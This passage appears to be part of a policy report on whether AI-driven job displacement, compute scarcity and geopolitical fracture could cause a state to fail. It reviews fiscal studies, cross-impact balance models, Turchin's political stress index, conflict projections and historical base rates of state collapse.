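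ITIF (2026), an American technology policy think tank, makes a similar argument with US figures. The labour share would have to drop from 57 to about 52 per cent in a single year for revenue to fall at all. It has fallen by an average of 0.1 points a year over the last 73 years. Even after such a drop, growth would bring revenue back above its old level a year later. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse of US revenue, but a government can get into serious trouble while its revenue is still growing, because pensions, public wages and interest payments rise as well.

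Dynan and colleagues consider both government revenue and spending. In their harshest scenario, AI raises annual productivity growth by one percentage point for 30 years, 6 per cent of workers lose their jobs permanently, and all the extra income goes to rich owners of capital. Even then, US federal debt rises from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to about 126 per cent, which is 49 percentage points below the official projection of 175 per cent.

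Much of this kind of improvement comes from spending growing more slowly than the economy. In a milder scenario, where everyone's income rises in proportion, the debt falls by 39 points, of which 30 come from slower spending growth and only 2 from revenue. Retired people's pensions, for example, rise with prices, not wages. Dynan and colleagues doubt that this would last, because politicians have usually kept most spending other than pensions and health care roughly stable relative to GDP. In *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) find that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut US deficits from about 6 to 2 per cent of GDP. But income support, the shift from wages to profits, higher interest rates, longer lives and an AI arms race could together cancel more than half of the gain.

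All these calculations are for the United States, which sells AI to the rest of the world. A country that buys it may miss much of the growth. For example, an insurer there might have sales of 100 million, spend 60 million on wages and keep 40 million as profit. If it replaces 15 million of wages with 10 million of AI services from abroad, its profit rises to 45 million, but its contribution to GDP falls from 100 million to 90 million, because the imported services count as another country's output. At the illustrative tax rates, the treasury collects 20.25 million instead of 24 million. If a domestic supplier had earned that 10 million as profit, the treasury would have collected 21.75 million.

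The country can still gain overall. The insurer may cut its prices, and its former staff may do something useful elsewhere. Most countries have gained from computers without making them. In the extreme scenario, however, the entire gain goes to capital. If foreigners own that capital, the importing country is left with about the same labour income as before, more unemployment and no windfall to share out. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* argues that the vast majority of countries should worry about their tax bases because a few companies may earn most of the profits and governments coordinate their taxes poorly. This concern is plausible but unproven, and Windfall Trust is campaigning for a new tax.

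Mediocre AI could be worse for public finances than brilliant AI. Korinek and colleagues describe a case in which AI replaces many workers but isn't much better than they were, and the economy is slow to add capital. GDP is 7.2 per cent higher than without AI, while labour income is lower by 4.3 per cent of GDP. Tax revenue is about 2 per cent higher than without AI if all capital income is taxed at 15 per cent, but about 5 per cent lower in absolute terms if the extra capital income escapes abroad. A scenario in which a country runs out of money could therefore involve cheap, adequate, foreign-owned AI rather than superhuman AI.

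### Chips, foreign clouds and electricity

AI can replace workers only if there is enough computing power to run it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that advanced chips may become the "currency of economic power". If AI agents can do the work of skilled staff, a country's output will depend less on the size of its population and more on how good its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. A shortage of chips would then limit a country's output as a shortage of workers does now.

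Few places make these chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, largely in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade or war there would cut supply to nearly everyone, including countries with no part in the dispute. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to build more of its own factories. That would protect American buyers, but a mid-sized importer would only switch from one foreign supplier to another.

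Export controls can also hit friendly countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that left 18 close partners free to buy advanced AI chips and limited sales to most other countries, including Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Buyers cannot rely on access that depends on decisions like these. Governments may also lift restrictions, so step 3 of the worked pathway needs a dispute serious enough for a government to keep them in place.

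Renting computing power avoids the need to buy chips but creates a dependence on cloud providers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold over 60 per cent of the world market for cloud services. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it that India had not joined. Nayara went to court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. This was a brief nuisance for one company, but a tax office or hospital system that relied on foreign AI would be less able to cope with a week's interruption.

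Electricity is a more local limit on computing power. Data centres used about a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity in 2023, and for several years the grid operator turned away most new ones around Dublin. New power stations and transmission lines take years to build, so a country can own chips and still lack the power to run them.

Whether scarce computing power saves jobs depends on how much it raises the price of AI. Suppose a piece of office work costs 20 when a person does it and 8 when AI does. If the price of computing power doubles, AI costs 16 and is still cheaper, but if it triples, AI costs 24 and the person is cheaper. Scarcity protects work where AI has only a small cost advantage, and where firms haven't yet reorganised around it. A firm that dismissed its claims department five years ago can't rehire it in a week, so for a while the country would lack both the AI and the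 workers to do the job.

A shortage of computing power in one country also does little to protect its workers from competition with AI in another. A software firm without enough chips may keep all its programmers at first and still lose its foreign customers to rivals with cheap AI, and the programmers then lose their jobs. For exporters, the shortage then makes displacement worse.

Korinek and colleagues also find that scarce capital hurts workers. When they make capital much harder to expand in the extreme scenario, GDP ends up 21 per cent higher than without AI instead of 32 per cent higher, and average wages end up 9 per cent lower instead of 10 per cent higher. This seems to contradict Flight's argument that expensive computing power would make people cheaper than machines. Flight expects firms to respond to the price, whereas Korinek and colleagues decide in advance how much work AI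 takes over. In their model, a high price therefore can't save any jobs, and owners of the scarce machines earn more. Flight is probably right about firms that haven't automated yet, and Korinek and colleagues' result fits firms that can no longer go back to using people. Capital in their model includes every kind of machine and building, so the result isn't a forecast about chips.

### From an empty treasury to lost authority

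Collins, whose account of state breakdown lies behind step 5 of the worked pathway, also has a theory of how states run short of money. Mökander and Schroeder (2021) summarise its geopolitical part in *AI and Social Theory*. A state tends to win wars if it has ample resources and sits at the edge of its region, where fewer enemies can reach it. As it gains territory, it has to spend more on supply and defence, and it gradually acquires enemies on several sides. Beyond a certain size, it stops expanding. Collins used this model to predict the breakdown of the Soviet Union in work dating from 1980.

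Overstretch leads to breakdown through a loss of legitimacy. Collins follows the German sociologist Max Weber in holding that rulers gain prestige at home from their country's power abroad. When the country has to retreat or can no longer afford its commitments, its rulers look incompetent just as they run short of money to pay their supporters. Some of the elite then start to think they would do better without the government.

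Importing AI doesn't involve conquering territory, so most of Collins's geographic argument doesn't apply. His argument about the gap between a state's resources and its commitments still does. Job losses to AI can shrink the resources, and an arms race of the kind Harris and colleagues consider can add to the commitments. A government that loses access to foreign AI might also lose prestige, as it would after a military defeat. That is a guess about a new kind of setback, and Collins's correct prediction about the Soviet Union isn't evidence for it.

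Greece is a strong counterexample to the step from missed payments to lost authority. Like the invented country, it shares a currency with its neighbours. By 2013 its economy had shrunk by about a quarter, and governments had repeatedly cut public wages and pensions. In the summer of 2015 it missed a payment to the International Monetary Fund and closed its banks for three weeks. Greece went through strikes, riots and several changes of government, but police and soldiers obeyed orders throughout, and no region broke away. Other eurozone countries lent it money on harsh terms. The worked pathway therefore needs a worse shortage than Greece had, or neighbours who are unable or unwilling to help, perhaps because AI has damaged their finances too.

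Korinek and colleagues' results suggest one way the shortage could be worse than it looks. In their extreme scenario, wages rise by a third for non-cognitive workers, a group that includes police officers. A government whose revenue has stayed flat would have to match that rise or lose officers to private employers. It could save money on office staff by using AI, but it would still be paying much more for the people it most needs to keep loyal. This effect would disappear if robots took over manual work as well.

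### Does a state need its citizens?

Some authors expect a government to stop serving people before it stops functioning. Governments have usually depended on citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which has given citizens some power over them. Jan Kulveit and co-authors argued in 2025 that AI could remove this dependence without any sudden takeover, a process they call *gradual disempowerment*. In their account, as people lose their place in production, culture and administration, institutions slowly stop acting in their interests.

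Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *accumulative* account of AI risk, from the same year, also proceeds by small steps but ends differently. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises both. In Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm", manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and lost rights each do limited damage. Together they wear down a society's ability to recover, until a further shock brings irreversible collapse. Kulveit and co-authors' account of gradual disempowerment ends with an effective state run largely by AI, with little democratic participation. That state hasn't failed by the half-the-country test, so their argument isn't evidence for state failure.

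Oil states are a rough guide to how governments might treat people whose labour they don't need, because producing oil takes few workers. Some have neglected or oppressed their people. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remains one, and several Gulf monarchies pay their citizens generously to prevent unrest. A government that doesn't need people's labour may still fear their anger or need their votes. This suggests that neglect isn't inevitable, though it remains a risk where institutions were already weak.

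Jedlička objects that every feedback in both accounts makes matters worse. In these accounts, people slide towards disaster without organising against it, which he finds implausible given how societies have responded to earlier technologies. He lists social mechanisms that could redirect the process: people act on their interpretation of what is happening, movements and counter-movements form, countries adopt AI at different speeds, and early choices become hard to reverse. He uses the term *social singularity* for a sudden social break caused by people's expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not that AI ever arrives.

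This is a serious problem for any pathway that needs decades of inaction, including the worked one. But Jedlička's mechanisms don't all help the state. A mass movement might force a government to share the gains from AI, or it might split the police and the army. If he is right that gradual accounts underestimate major social conflict, a slow, quiet decline is less likely and a violent crisis somewhat more likely. He doesn't estimate how often opposition succeeds, and he uses historical cases mainly as illustrations, so his paper shows that pathways need more branches but not which branch is likely.

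Expectations could also make step 4 happen sooner. Jedlička uses the standard example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, lenders who believe that AI will ruin a country's tax base may demand higher interest years before revenue falls, and the higher interest can cause the default they feared.

### How the drivers feed each other

Displacement, compute scarcity and geopolitical fracture are more dangerous together because they can reinforce one another. Suppose the invented country tries to replace its lost wage-tax revenue by taxing its foreign AI suppliers, and their home government responds with the restrictions in step 3. Revenue falls again, which gives the treasury even more reason to tax the suppliers' profits.

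Geopolitical fracture and scarce computing power can reinforce each other even when taxes are not involved. Rival blocs that see AI as a source of military power buy more chips and try harder to deny them to others. Hendrycks and colleagues expect great powers to deter each other by threatening to sabotage any rival project that comes close to dominance, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think this deterrence could be stable. If a data centre were struck, a small country renting capacity there would lose it even though no one had targeted that country.

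Other feedbacks would dampen the crisis. Flight predicts that computing power will become more expensive, which would slow further automation. Displaced office workers can vote, and many of them are good at organising. Government action will largely determine whether the reinforcing or the dampening feedbacks are stronger.

In theory, a state could afford redistribution. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would keep cognitive workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI and still leave everyone else over 20 per cent better off. Korinek and colleagues compare this to US spending on Social Security and Medicare combined, and note that no country has made transfers on that scale in response to new technology. A country that imported its AI and saw the gains go abroad would have much less to redistribute.

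**New taxes** can fill the gap if the government can collect them. In the tax example, raising the rate on capital from 15 to about 19 per cent brings revenue back to 24 per cent of GDP. If the government can't tax 15 of the 55 points of capital income, the rate on the rest has to be about 26 per cent. Paying for the 9 per cent transfer as well takes a rate of about 35 per cent if all capital income can be taxed and 49 per cent if those 15 points can't, and a rate that high would give more companies a reason to leave. Korinek and Lockwood also examine taxes on robots, computing power and tokens, the units of text by which companies often price AI use. A tax on use is easier for an importer to collect than a tax on foreign profits, but it makes AI more expensive for domestic firms. Windfall Trust proposes a progressive global tax on corporate profits, which needs the international cooperation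 that geopolitical fracture destroys.

Borrowing gives a government time and makes sense if growth is on the way, but it is riskier for a country that misses the growth. Dynan and colleagues note that faster growth generally raises interest rates, and investors can move money across borders. An AI boom in America could therefore raise the invented country's borrowing costs without raising its revenue.

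**Alliances** can provide chips, loans and a common tax policy. A small ally may have more bargaining power than its size suggests. The Netherlands, for instance, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But an ally that supplies computing power can also demand a say in how the receiving country is run, and joining one bloc may lead the other to cut off trade.

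Repression changes the meaning of "failure" more than any other response. Step 5 requires police and soldiers to refuse orders, and AI may reduce the number of people a government has to rely on. Cameras and software can track opponents with few officers, and they keep working when wages are late. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Such a state could be poor, hated and very hard to overthrow. That would count against the worked pathway's ending, even though the people living there might prefer a collapse. A government that rents its AI from abroad is less protected, because the supplier can switch it off. Technicians, power-station workers and commanders also still have to cooperate. Scenario writers who have such a state fail need to explain who stops cooperating and why machines can't replace them.

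## Can a model generate the pathways instead of an author?

A model can generate pathways without its author deciding in advance that the state will fail. The author still has to choose the model's parts and describe how they affect each other, but expresses those judgements as scores or equations instead of a story. Readers can inspect these more easily, and sometimes find that an outcome depends on one number.

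### How cross-impact balance works

*Cross-impact balance*, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, scores how each possible development promotes or hinders the others and finds the combinations that sustain themselves. Users list the parts of a system, called *descriptors*, and give each a few possible states. CFG's scenario team began in much the same way, but it ruled out combinations through discussion instead of the arithmetic that cross-impact balance uses.

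Suppose the invented country in the worked pathway has three descriptors with two states each. Work is *absorbed* if new jobs replace the ones AI takes, and *displaced* if they don't. Compute is *open* or *restricted*, and the state is *solvent* or *failing*. Each row below shows how one state affects the other descriptors.

| | Points for absorbed | Points for open | Points for solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
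| Work absorbed | – | 0 | +2 |
| Work displaced | – | 0 | −1 |
| Compute open | −1 | – | +2 |
| Compute restricted | +1 | – | −2 |
| State solvent | +2 | +1 | – |
| State failing | −2 | −1 | – |

A point for one state is a point against its opposite, so +2 for solvent also means −2 for failing. The numbers are invented, but each needs a reason. Open compute makes AI cheap, which displaces workers, but it also helps the economy grow. A solvent government can hire people or subsidise employers, and foreign chip suppliers see it as a better customer than a failing one.

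To test a combination, add up the points that each descriptor receives from the other two. In "absorbed, open, solvent", absorbed work gets −1 from open compute and +2 from the solvent state. The total is +1, so work stays absorbed. Open compute gets +1 from the state and nothing from work, so it stays open. Solvency gets +2 from each of the others. No descriptor has a reason to change, so the combination sustains itself, or is *consistent*. These are the totals for all eight combinations:

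| Combination | Absorbed | Open | Solvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed, open, solvent | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Absorbed, open, failing | −3 | −1 | +4 |
| Absorbed, restricted, solvent | +3 | +1 | 0 |
| Absorbed, restricted, failing | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Displaced, open, solvent | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Displaced, open, failing | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| Displaced, restricted, solvent | +3 | +1 | −3 |
| Displaced, restricted, failing | −1 | −1 | −3 |

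A positive total favours absorbed, open or solvent, and a negative total favours the opposite. The top and bottom rows are the only ones where every condition agrees with its total, so the country has two stable outcomes, one good and one bad.

Suppose a solvent state can't bring jobs back, as Exley argues about stimulus. Its effect on work falls from +2 to 0. Absorbed work now totals −1 in the top row, so the good outcome no longer sustains itself. "Displaced, open, solvent" is stable instead. Open compute keeps people out of work, but it also gives the state +2, which outweighs the −1 from displaced work. The failing outcome is still stable.

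A single score therefore determines whether jobs return or displacement persists under a working government. The failing outcome depends on a different score, the +1 by which a failing state promotes restricted compute. If foreign suppliers instead eased restrictions on a government in trouble, compute would always return to open, and no combination that includes a failing state would be consistent, given the other original scores. Both scores are hard to estimate from past events.

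The method can also trace where an inconsistent combination leads. If every descriptor moves at the same time to the state its total favours, and stays the same if there is a tie, "displaced, open, solvent" turns into the good outcome. An outcome and all the combinations that end at it form its *basin*. Here the good outcome's basin has three combinations and the bad outcome's has two. The other three combinations never settle. "Absorbed, open, failing" and "displaced, restricted, solvent" turn into each other, and "displaced, open, failing" joins the same cycle. The basins depend on the rule. If only the descriptor whose state is most at odds with its total moves at each step, "absorbed, open, failing" goes straight to the good outcome.

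### A model of the whole world

The Cascade Institute, a Canadian research centre, has used cross-impact balance on a much larger scale. *Polycrisis Core Model* (Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues, 2025) presents version 2.5 of a model used to look for stable states of the world in 2040. Its 11 descriptors, which include the economy, type of government, world order, conflict, climate and information technology, have 45 possible states in total, which form 4.05 million combinations. The team made over 1,800 judgements, each from −3 to +3, about how a state of one descriptor would affect a state of another. For example, it gave +3 to the effect of "nonocracy", the absence of a central state, on international fragmentation.

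Only 11 of the combinations are fully consistent. Homer-Dixon and colleagues group nine of them as "Illiberal Decline", a future of poverty, inequality, authoritarianism and violence. The other two are a general collapse called "Mad Max" and a much better world called "Hope".

| Outcome | Consistent scenarios | Size of basin | Total impact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illiberal Decline | 9 | about 3.04 million | 53–63 each |
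| Mad Max | 1 | about 540,000 | 116 |
| Hope | 1 | about 11,000 | 81 |

The total impact score adds up how strongly a scenario's states support each other. The team reads it as a measure of stability and emphasises that Hope scores highly. Mad Max, the collapsed world, scores even higher, so by this measure it would be the hardest to leave.

Mad Max is the only consistent scenario with nonocracy, the absence of central states. It also has economic failure, widespread violence and failed industrial food production, but its rollout of information technology is limited. An unmanaged rollout appears in four of the Illiberal Decline scenarios, including the three with the largest basins, alongside low growth and civil or proxy wars.

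This result counts against a future in which states fail across the world and AI stays in wide use. It doesn't rule out AI as a cause of state failure, because a consistent scenario describes conditions in 2040, not the events that led to them. A collapsed economy might have little information technology because nobody could power or pay for it, even if AI had helped cause the collapse. The result also isn't much evidence about one country, because the descriptor concerns the kind of government that prevails globally. The descriptors don't include lost jobs or tax revenue, so the model can't test the worked pathway's early steps.

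The nine Illiberal Decline scenarios are also less varied than they look. Some differ only in how much the climate warms, and others only in the kind of war or the type of government. When two consistent scenarios differ in a single descriptor, the rest of the scenario is the same in both, so that descriptor's two states must have exactly equal scores. Allowing for these ties, the nine reduce to four. Changing one score by a point could therefore remove several of the scenarios, though close variants would probably survive.

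### Why a basin's size is not a probability

About three-quarters of the combinations lead to Illiberal Decline and 13 per cent to Mad Max. Each combination counts once in these figures, however absurd it is, so they are not the chances of each outcome. A world with both a great-power war and thick global governance counts as much as one that closely resembles the present. A probability would have to take account of what is likely to happen from the real world's one starting point.

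Basin sizes also depend on how finely the team divides each descriptor. In the three-part example, splitting "restricted" into "embargo" and "power shortage" would add four combinations, all with restricted compute, although nothing about the country would change. As the example showed, the rule for moving between combinations affects basin sizes too. The 11 basins add up to about 3.59 million combinations, so some 460,000 belong to none of them, presumably because they end in cycles.

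Homer-Dixon and colleagues also claim that consistent scenarios are the world's most probable futures because they are stable and persistent. A stable state is hard to leave, but that doesn't mean the world will reach it by a given date. The present is apparently not among their 11 scenarios, since ten are worse than the present and the other is far better. If the world could be in an unstable state in 2025, it could be in one 15 years later. Stability would be a better guide to probability if the world usually settled quickly, but the model doesn't represent how long settling takes.

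Another problem is that the model's scores measure the team's confidence in an effect rather than the size of the effect. A weak effect that the team is confident about can therefore count for more than a strong one it is unsure about. A zero can mean no effect, effects that cancel out, or too much uncertainty to judge, so the calculation treats an unknown effect as if it were no effect.

Homer-Dixon and colleagues believe that errors in the scores are mostly unbiased and will tend to cancel out. That may hold in a large matrix, but changing one score in the three-part example replaced its good outcome, so readers need to see this assumption tested before relying on it. The team plans to release the full matrix with the reasons for its scores, so other people can enter their own. This is an advantage over a written scenario, in which a reader can dispute an assumption but can't easily work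 out what would follow from changing it.

### Equations for political pressure

*Structural-demographic theory* starts from patterns in history rather than from opinions about the future, as cross-impact balance does. Jack Goldstone founded the theory, and Peter Turchin, who models history mathematically, developed it further. *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (Turchin, 2013) borrows Goldstone's comparison of political instability to earthquakes. Pressure builds slowly and is measurable, but the trigger is hard to predict. In Tunisia, for example, a fruit vendor triggered the Arab Spring by setting himself on fire.

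The theory divides pressure into three parts, which Turchin multiplies to obtain a political stress index:

Stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

Mass mobilisation potential is (1/*w*) × the share of people who live in cities × the share aged 20 to 29. Here *w* is the relative wage, an ordinary worker's wage divided by GDP per person. It differs from the labour share, which includes the salaries of chief executives and other members of the elite. Low relative wages give people a grievance, cities make it easier for them to organise, and people in their twenties are more likely to take up radical politics.

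State fiscal distress is public debt relative to GDP, multiplied by a measure of public distrust in the state.

Elite mobilisation potential is (1/*ε*) × (*e*/*s*), where *ε* is the average elite income relative to GDP per person, *e* is the elite's share of the population, and *s* is the number of government jobs per person. It rises when elites earn less or when more of them compete for each post. Turchin calls it *elite overproduction* when a society has more elites and would-be elites than positions for them. Those who fail to get a position may turn against the system and lead its opponents.

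Wages connect the parts. In Turchin's equation, they depend on GDP per person, on the ratio of demand for labour to its supply, and on a term for norms and power, such as the strength of unions. When wages lag behind growth, more of the economy's output goes to elites:

*ε* = (1 − *λw*)/*e*

where *λ* is the share of the population in work, roughly a half. High profits also attract newcomers, so the elite grows at a rate of

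d*e*/d*t* = *μ*₀(*w*₀ − *w*)/*w*

where *w*₀ is the relative wage at which nobody rises or falls on balance, and *μ*₀ sets the speed. Substituting the income equation into the elite term gives *e*²/[*s*(1 − *λw*)]. Pressure from elites therefore grows with the square of their number.

AI could affect several of these terms. Weaker demand for labour would lower wages, and displaced professionals could become frustrated elites. If a government used AI to cut a third of its posts, elite pressure would rise by half. But Turchin expects *λ* to stay within narrow limits, and the wage term counts only people with jobs, so mass unemployment would affect the index mostly through their pay. An ageing population would also lower the youth term, making a rich country like the invented one look calmer.

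Turchin tests the model on the decades before the American Civil War, using four north-eastern states. Relative wages in the model rise until about 1820 and then fall, as they did in the data. The size of the elite roughly triples every decade between 1840 and 1870, and the index, already rising in the 1840s, rises sharply during the 1850s. The model fits the timing impressively well, but he chose some of the parameters with the same data in mind. He also held state finances constant, because the government had no fiscal crisis. The equations contain no term for slavery, so they can at best explain why the conflict turned violent when it did, not what it was about.

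*Political Stress Index of Poland* (Stachowiak and Pasek, 2024) finds no appreciable unrest at present, and its simulated index closely matches the fall of communism. In 1989, however, Poland's rulers negotiated the end of their regime and the state went on governing, so high political stress can precede a change of power without war or state failure.

### Many runs instead of one

An index of pressure doesn't show what happens after it peaks. *A History of Possible Futures* (Turchin, Witoszek and colleagues, 2018) proposes *multipath forecasting* to explore what could follow. The idea comes from weather forecasters, who run a model many times and report how often each outcome occurs. Here the outcomes would range from rapid recovery to complete collapse.

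Their plan has three stages. Researchers would first study eight societies in depth, then collect data on about 200 societies that went through crises in the past five centuries. Finally, they would build models of individuals and of whole societies, and use them to "predict" past crises. They would correct the models repeatedly until they match history, and test them separately on four cases from outside Europe. The separate test matters because a model corrected enough times will fit the cases used to correct it, whether or not it can predict new ones.

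In *Multipath Forecasting*, Turchin (2021) built a prototype model, fitted it to nineteenth- and twentieth-century American history, and ran it beyond 2020 under different policies.

A small calculation with the 2013 equations shows how policy can make runs diverge. In it, *μ*₀ is 0.002 a year and *w*₀ is 1, the values Turchin used for the nineteenth century. Elites start at 2 per cent of the population and the relative wage at 0.8. Everything else, including public debt and distrust, stays constant. After 20 years, the government in one run does nothing, while the government in the other raises the relative wage to 1.25 and keeps it there.

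| | Mass pressure | Elite pressure | Stress index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Year 20, before the reform | 1.00 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Year 20, just after the reform | 0.64 | 3.60 | 2.30 |
| Year 45, with the reform | 0.64 | 1.60 | 1.02 |
| Year 45, without the reform | 1.00 | 4.52 | 4.52 |

The reform doesn't lower the index at first. Workers are better off, but the elite has already grown to 3 per cent of the population and now has to share a smaller income. It takes another 25 years of high wages for the elite to shrink to its old size. In the meantime, a government would have to defend a policy that has angered its most powerful citizens and hasn't yet calmed the country.

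*A review essay on End Times* (Goldstone, 2023) describes a similar pattern in the prototype's results for the United States. Turchin found the runs "rather grim" and concluded that it was too late to avert the current crisis. Stability could return in the next generation only if the country reversed its extreme concentration of wealth over several decades. Goldstone is even more pessimistic about whether the country will do this. He admits that he is "anything but an objective reviewer", since he founded the theory.

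Goldstone reports Turchin's finding that 75 per cent of past crises ended in revolution, civil war or both. The figure covers only societies that had already entered a crisis, so it doesn't measure the chance that a country under pressure will break down. The exceptions include England, which reformed its Parliament in 1832 and kept reforming into the 1860s, and Russia, which freed its serfs in the 1860s and delayed revolution by about half a century.

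### Does the theory measure what it claims to?

In *Futurology Needs to Focus on Measurable Variables, Causality and Social Structural Models* (2018), the anthropologist David Lempert welcomes the aim of the 2018 proposal but objects to its methods. He argues that the project repeats the mistakes of earlier theories of historical cycles. Those theories found patterns in long series of data without a clear, testable account of what caused them. He also thinks that adding emotions, narratives and cultural habits brings back subjective variables that social scientists had good reason to abandon.

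His most useful point is that variables can measure the same thing under different names and so seem to confirm each other. The stress index is open to this criticism because, in the calculation above, low wages are the only source of trouble but enter both the mass and the elite terms. An author who presented rising elite numbers and low pay as two independent warnings would be counting one cause twice. Turchin can partly answer this criticism because he states how wages affect elites instead of only noting that the two move together. Multiplying the terms is still a choice, and it makes the index rise faster than an average would.

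The objection to subjective variables seems weaker. Public trust is hard to measure, but it is still relevant to whether soldiers obey a bankrupt government. The project needs a measure of trust that researchers set before they know how each case ended.

### Fiscal strain instead of political crisis

Zeng, Blank and Schroeder (2025), in *Using AI to model future societal instability*, accept that pressure is building but expect a slower outcome than Turchin does. In their account, the problem is that a government owes more pensions and health care to old people while fewer people of working age pay taxes. In their comparison of four countries up to 2050, the share of the population aged 15 to 64 falls by about 15 percentage points in China from its 2010 peak, about four in the United States, and about two in Sweden and India.

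They predict a fiscal crisis in China and stability in Sweden. India will probably need more tax revenue, and the United States will need the political will to pay for rising costs. By "instability" they mean political tension or a major change of direction, which a government can ease, not the sudden breakdown Turchin has in mind. A country could therefore fit their forecast without coming close to state failure.

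Their case for the Chinese crisis rests more on their reasoning than on their numbers. They projected the ratio of government revenue to spending by extending its recent trend in a straight line, and because recent years were stable, the projections are roughly flat to 2050. The crisis comes from their argument about ageing and a press forecast that China's basic pension will run out by 2035. A straight line also can't show a government losing its lenders, which is the point at which the worked pathway moves from strain to default.

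In December 2023 the team also gave its data to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and asked for a forecast. They say Claude's forecast overlaps with theirs. But Claude forecast that China's revenue would fall from 26 to 23 per cent of GDP and its spending from 35 to 31 per cent, which would narrow the deficit slightly. It also forecast a rise in India's working-age share, whereas the team's data show a fall. One reply from a model whose workings nobody could inspect is very weak confirmation of the team's forecast.

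Zeng and colleagues are more convincing when they question elite overproduction. The share of people with higher education is rising steeply in China, so Turchin's theory should predict severe instability there too, unless the state represses it. They doubt that surplus graduates bring governments down, because groups with high status and low pay have long existed without doing so. They concede, however, that automation could take middle-class jobs and cause a dramatic political shift.

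In the worked pathway, the two theories complement each other more than their authors' dispute suggests, because Collins's account of state breakdown requires both a shortage of money and a divided elite. AI also complicates the measure that Zeng and colleagues use. AI could do the work of China's missing workers and ease the strain if the government can tax the output, but where it puts people out of work, a large working-age population no longer guarantees a large tax base.

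### Projecting conflict over decades

In a 2016 paper, the Norwegian conflict researcher Håvard Hegre and his co-authors produce probabilities of armed conflict directly. They start from the *shared socioeconomic pathways*, five accounts of the world to 2100 that climate scientists use. One describes sustainable development, for example, and another rivalry between regions. Each has its own projections of population, education and economic growth.

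The team estimated how such factors had affected civil conflict from 1960 to 2013, then simulated each country year by year. A country's projected income, education and population give it a risk of conflict, a random draw decides whether conflict occurs, and the result changes the risk for the following year. Repeating the simulation many times shows how often conflict occurs under each pathway. Models that forecast a year or two ahead can use current political events, but a projection to 2100 has to rely on slow-moving conditions like income and education.

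Hegre and his co-authors found that conflict fell most in the pathways with heavy investment in broad social development, above all in poor countries. Making rich countries richer helped much less. In 2013, Hegre and others had projected that the share of countries with internal armed conflict would fall from about 15 per cent in 2009 to 7 per cent in 2050. But the number of conflicts rose over the following decade, which is a reason for caution, although the projection for 2050 could still prove right.

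These projections measure armed conflict, not state failure. They also take economic growth as given, so a war in the simulation doesn't make the country poorer, and they leave out the feedback loop in which lost revenue leads to disorder and disorder reduces revenue further.

The greatest difficulty in applying this method to AI is the link between income and peace. Such a model estimates a lower risk of conflict when GDP per person is higher, so it would treat the growth in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario as reducing that risk. But the link comes from decades in which growth usually raised workers' incomes too, which it doesn't do in that scenario. A forecaster using the method would need data on who receives a country's income as well as how much there is.

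## How often do states fail?

Forecasters can begin to assess whether AI could bring down a state by counting how often states have failed for any reason. The annual rate ranges from almost zero to 2 per cent, depending on how they define failure and which countries they include.

### What 1.9 per cent a year means

Goldstone and colleagues counted 141 episodes of instability between 1955 and 2003. Their data cover about 7,500 country-years (one country observed for one year), so instability began in 1.9 per cent of them. If a country faced that risk every year, its chance of at least one new episode in 30 years would be 1 − 0.981³⁰, or 44 per cent.

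The arithmetic is right, but 44 per cent is a bad forecast for almost any particular country, because it averages countries with very different risks. Argentina, Benin and Ghana each appear twice on the list and Pakistan appears four times, while Canada and Sweden never appear. Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 49 of the 141 episodes. These differences in risk also make 44 per cent too high as an average. Suppose half the world's countries have a yearly risk of 3.8 per cent and the other half have none. The yearly average is still 1.9 per cent, but the 30-year chance is 69 per cent in the first half and zero in the second, which averages 34 per cent.

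The 44 per cent figure is also not the chance of state failure, because many of the 141 episodes were far milder than a collapse. Armenia's episode, for example, began in July 1995 when the president suspended the most influential opposition party, according to the Political Instability Task Force. Of the 141 episodes, 44 consisted only of an adverse regime change, 25 only of a revolutionary or ethnic war, and one only of political mass killing. The other 71 combined several of these.

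The published list doesn't separate collapses from other regime changes, so any figure for collapses depends on assumptions. If all 71 combined episodes included an adverse regime change, and a third of all adverse regime changes were complete or near-complete collapses of authority, there would be 115 changes and about 38 collapses, or 0.5 per cent a year.

Lambach, Johais and Bayer (2020), in *Militarization, factionalism and political transitions*, use a stricter definition. They count a state as collapsed if, for at least six consecutive months, it has no significant capacity to make and carry out binding rules, control the means of violence or collect taxes. They find 17 cases from 1960 to 2007. If we again assume about 7,500 country-years, since the period is almost as long, the rate is 0.23 per cent a year, or 7 per cent over 30 years.

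Even this figure includes cases unlike the worked pathway. Lambach and colleagues excluded two of the 17 cases, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003, from their analysis because foreign armies had invaded. Four others, including Bosnia in 1992 and Congo in 1960, were new states that had never had much control. Without these six, the rate is 0.15 per cent a year, or about 4 per cent over 30 years.

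### The record of rich states

None of the 15 collapses that Lambach and colleagues analysed took place in a high-income country. Lebanon, a regional banking centre until its civil war began in 1975, was probably among the most prosperous.

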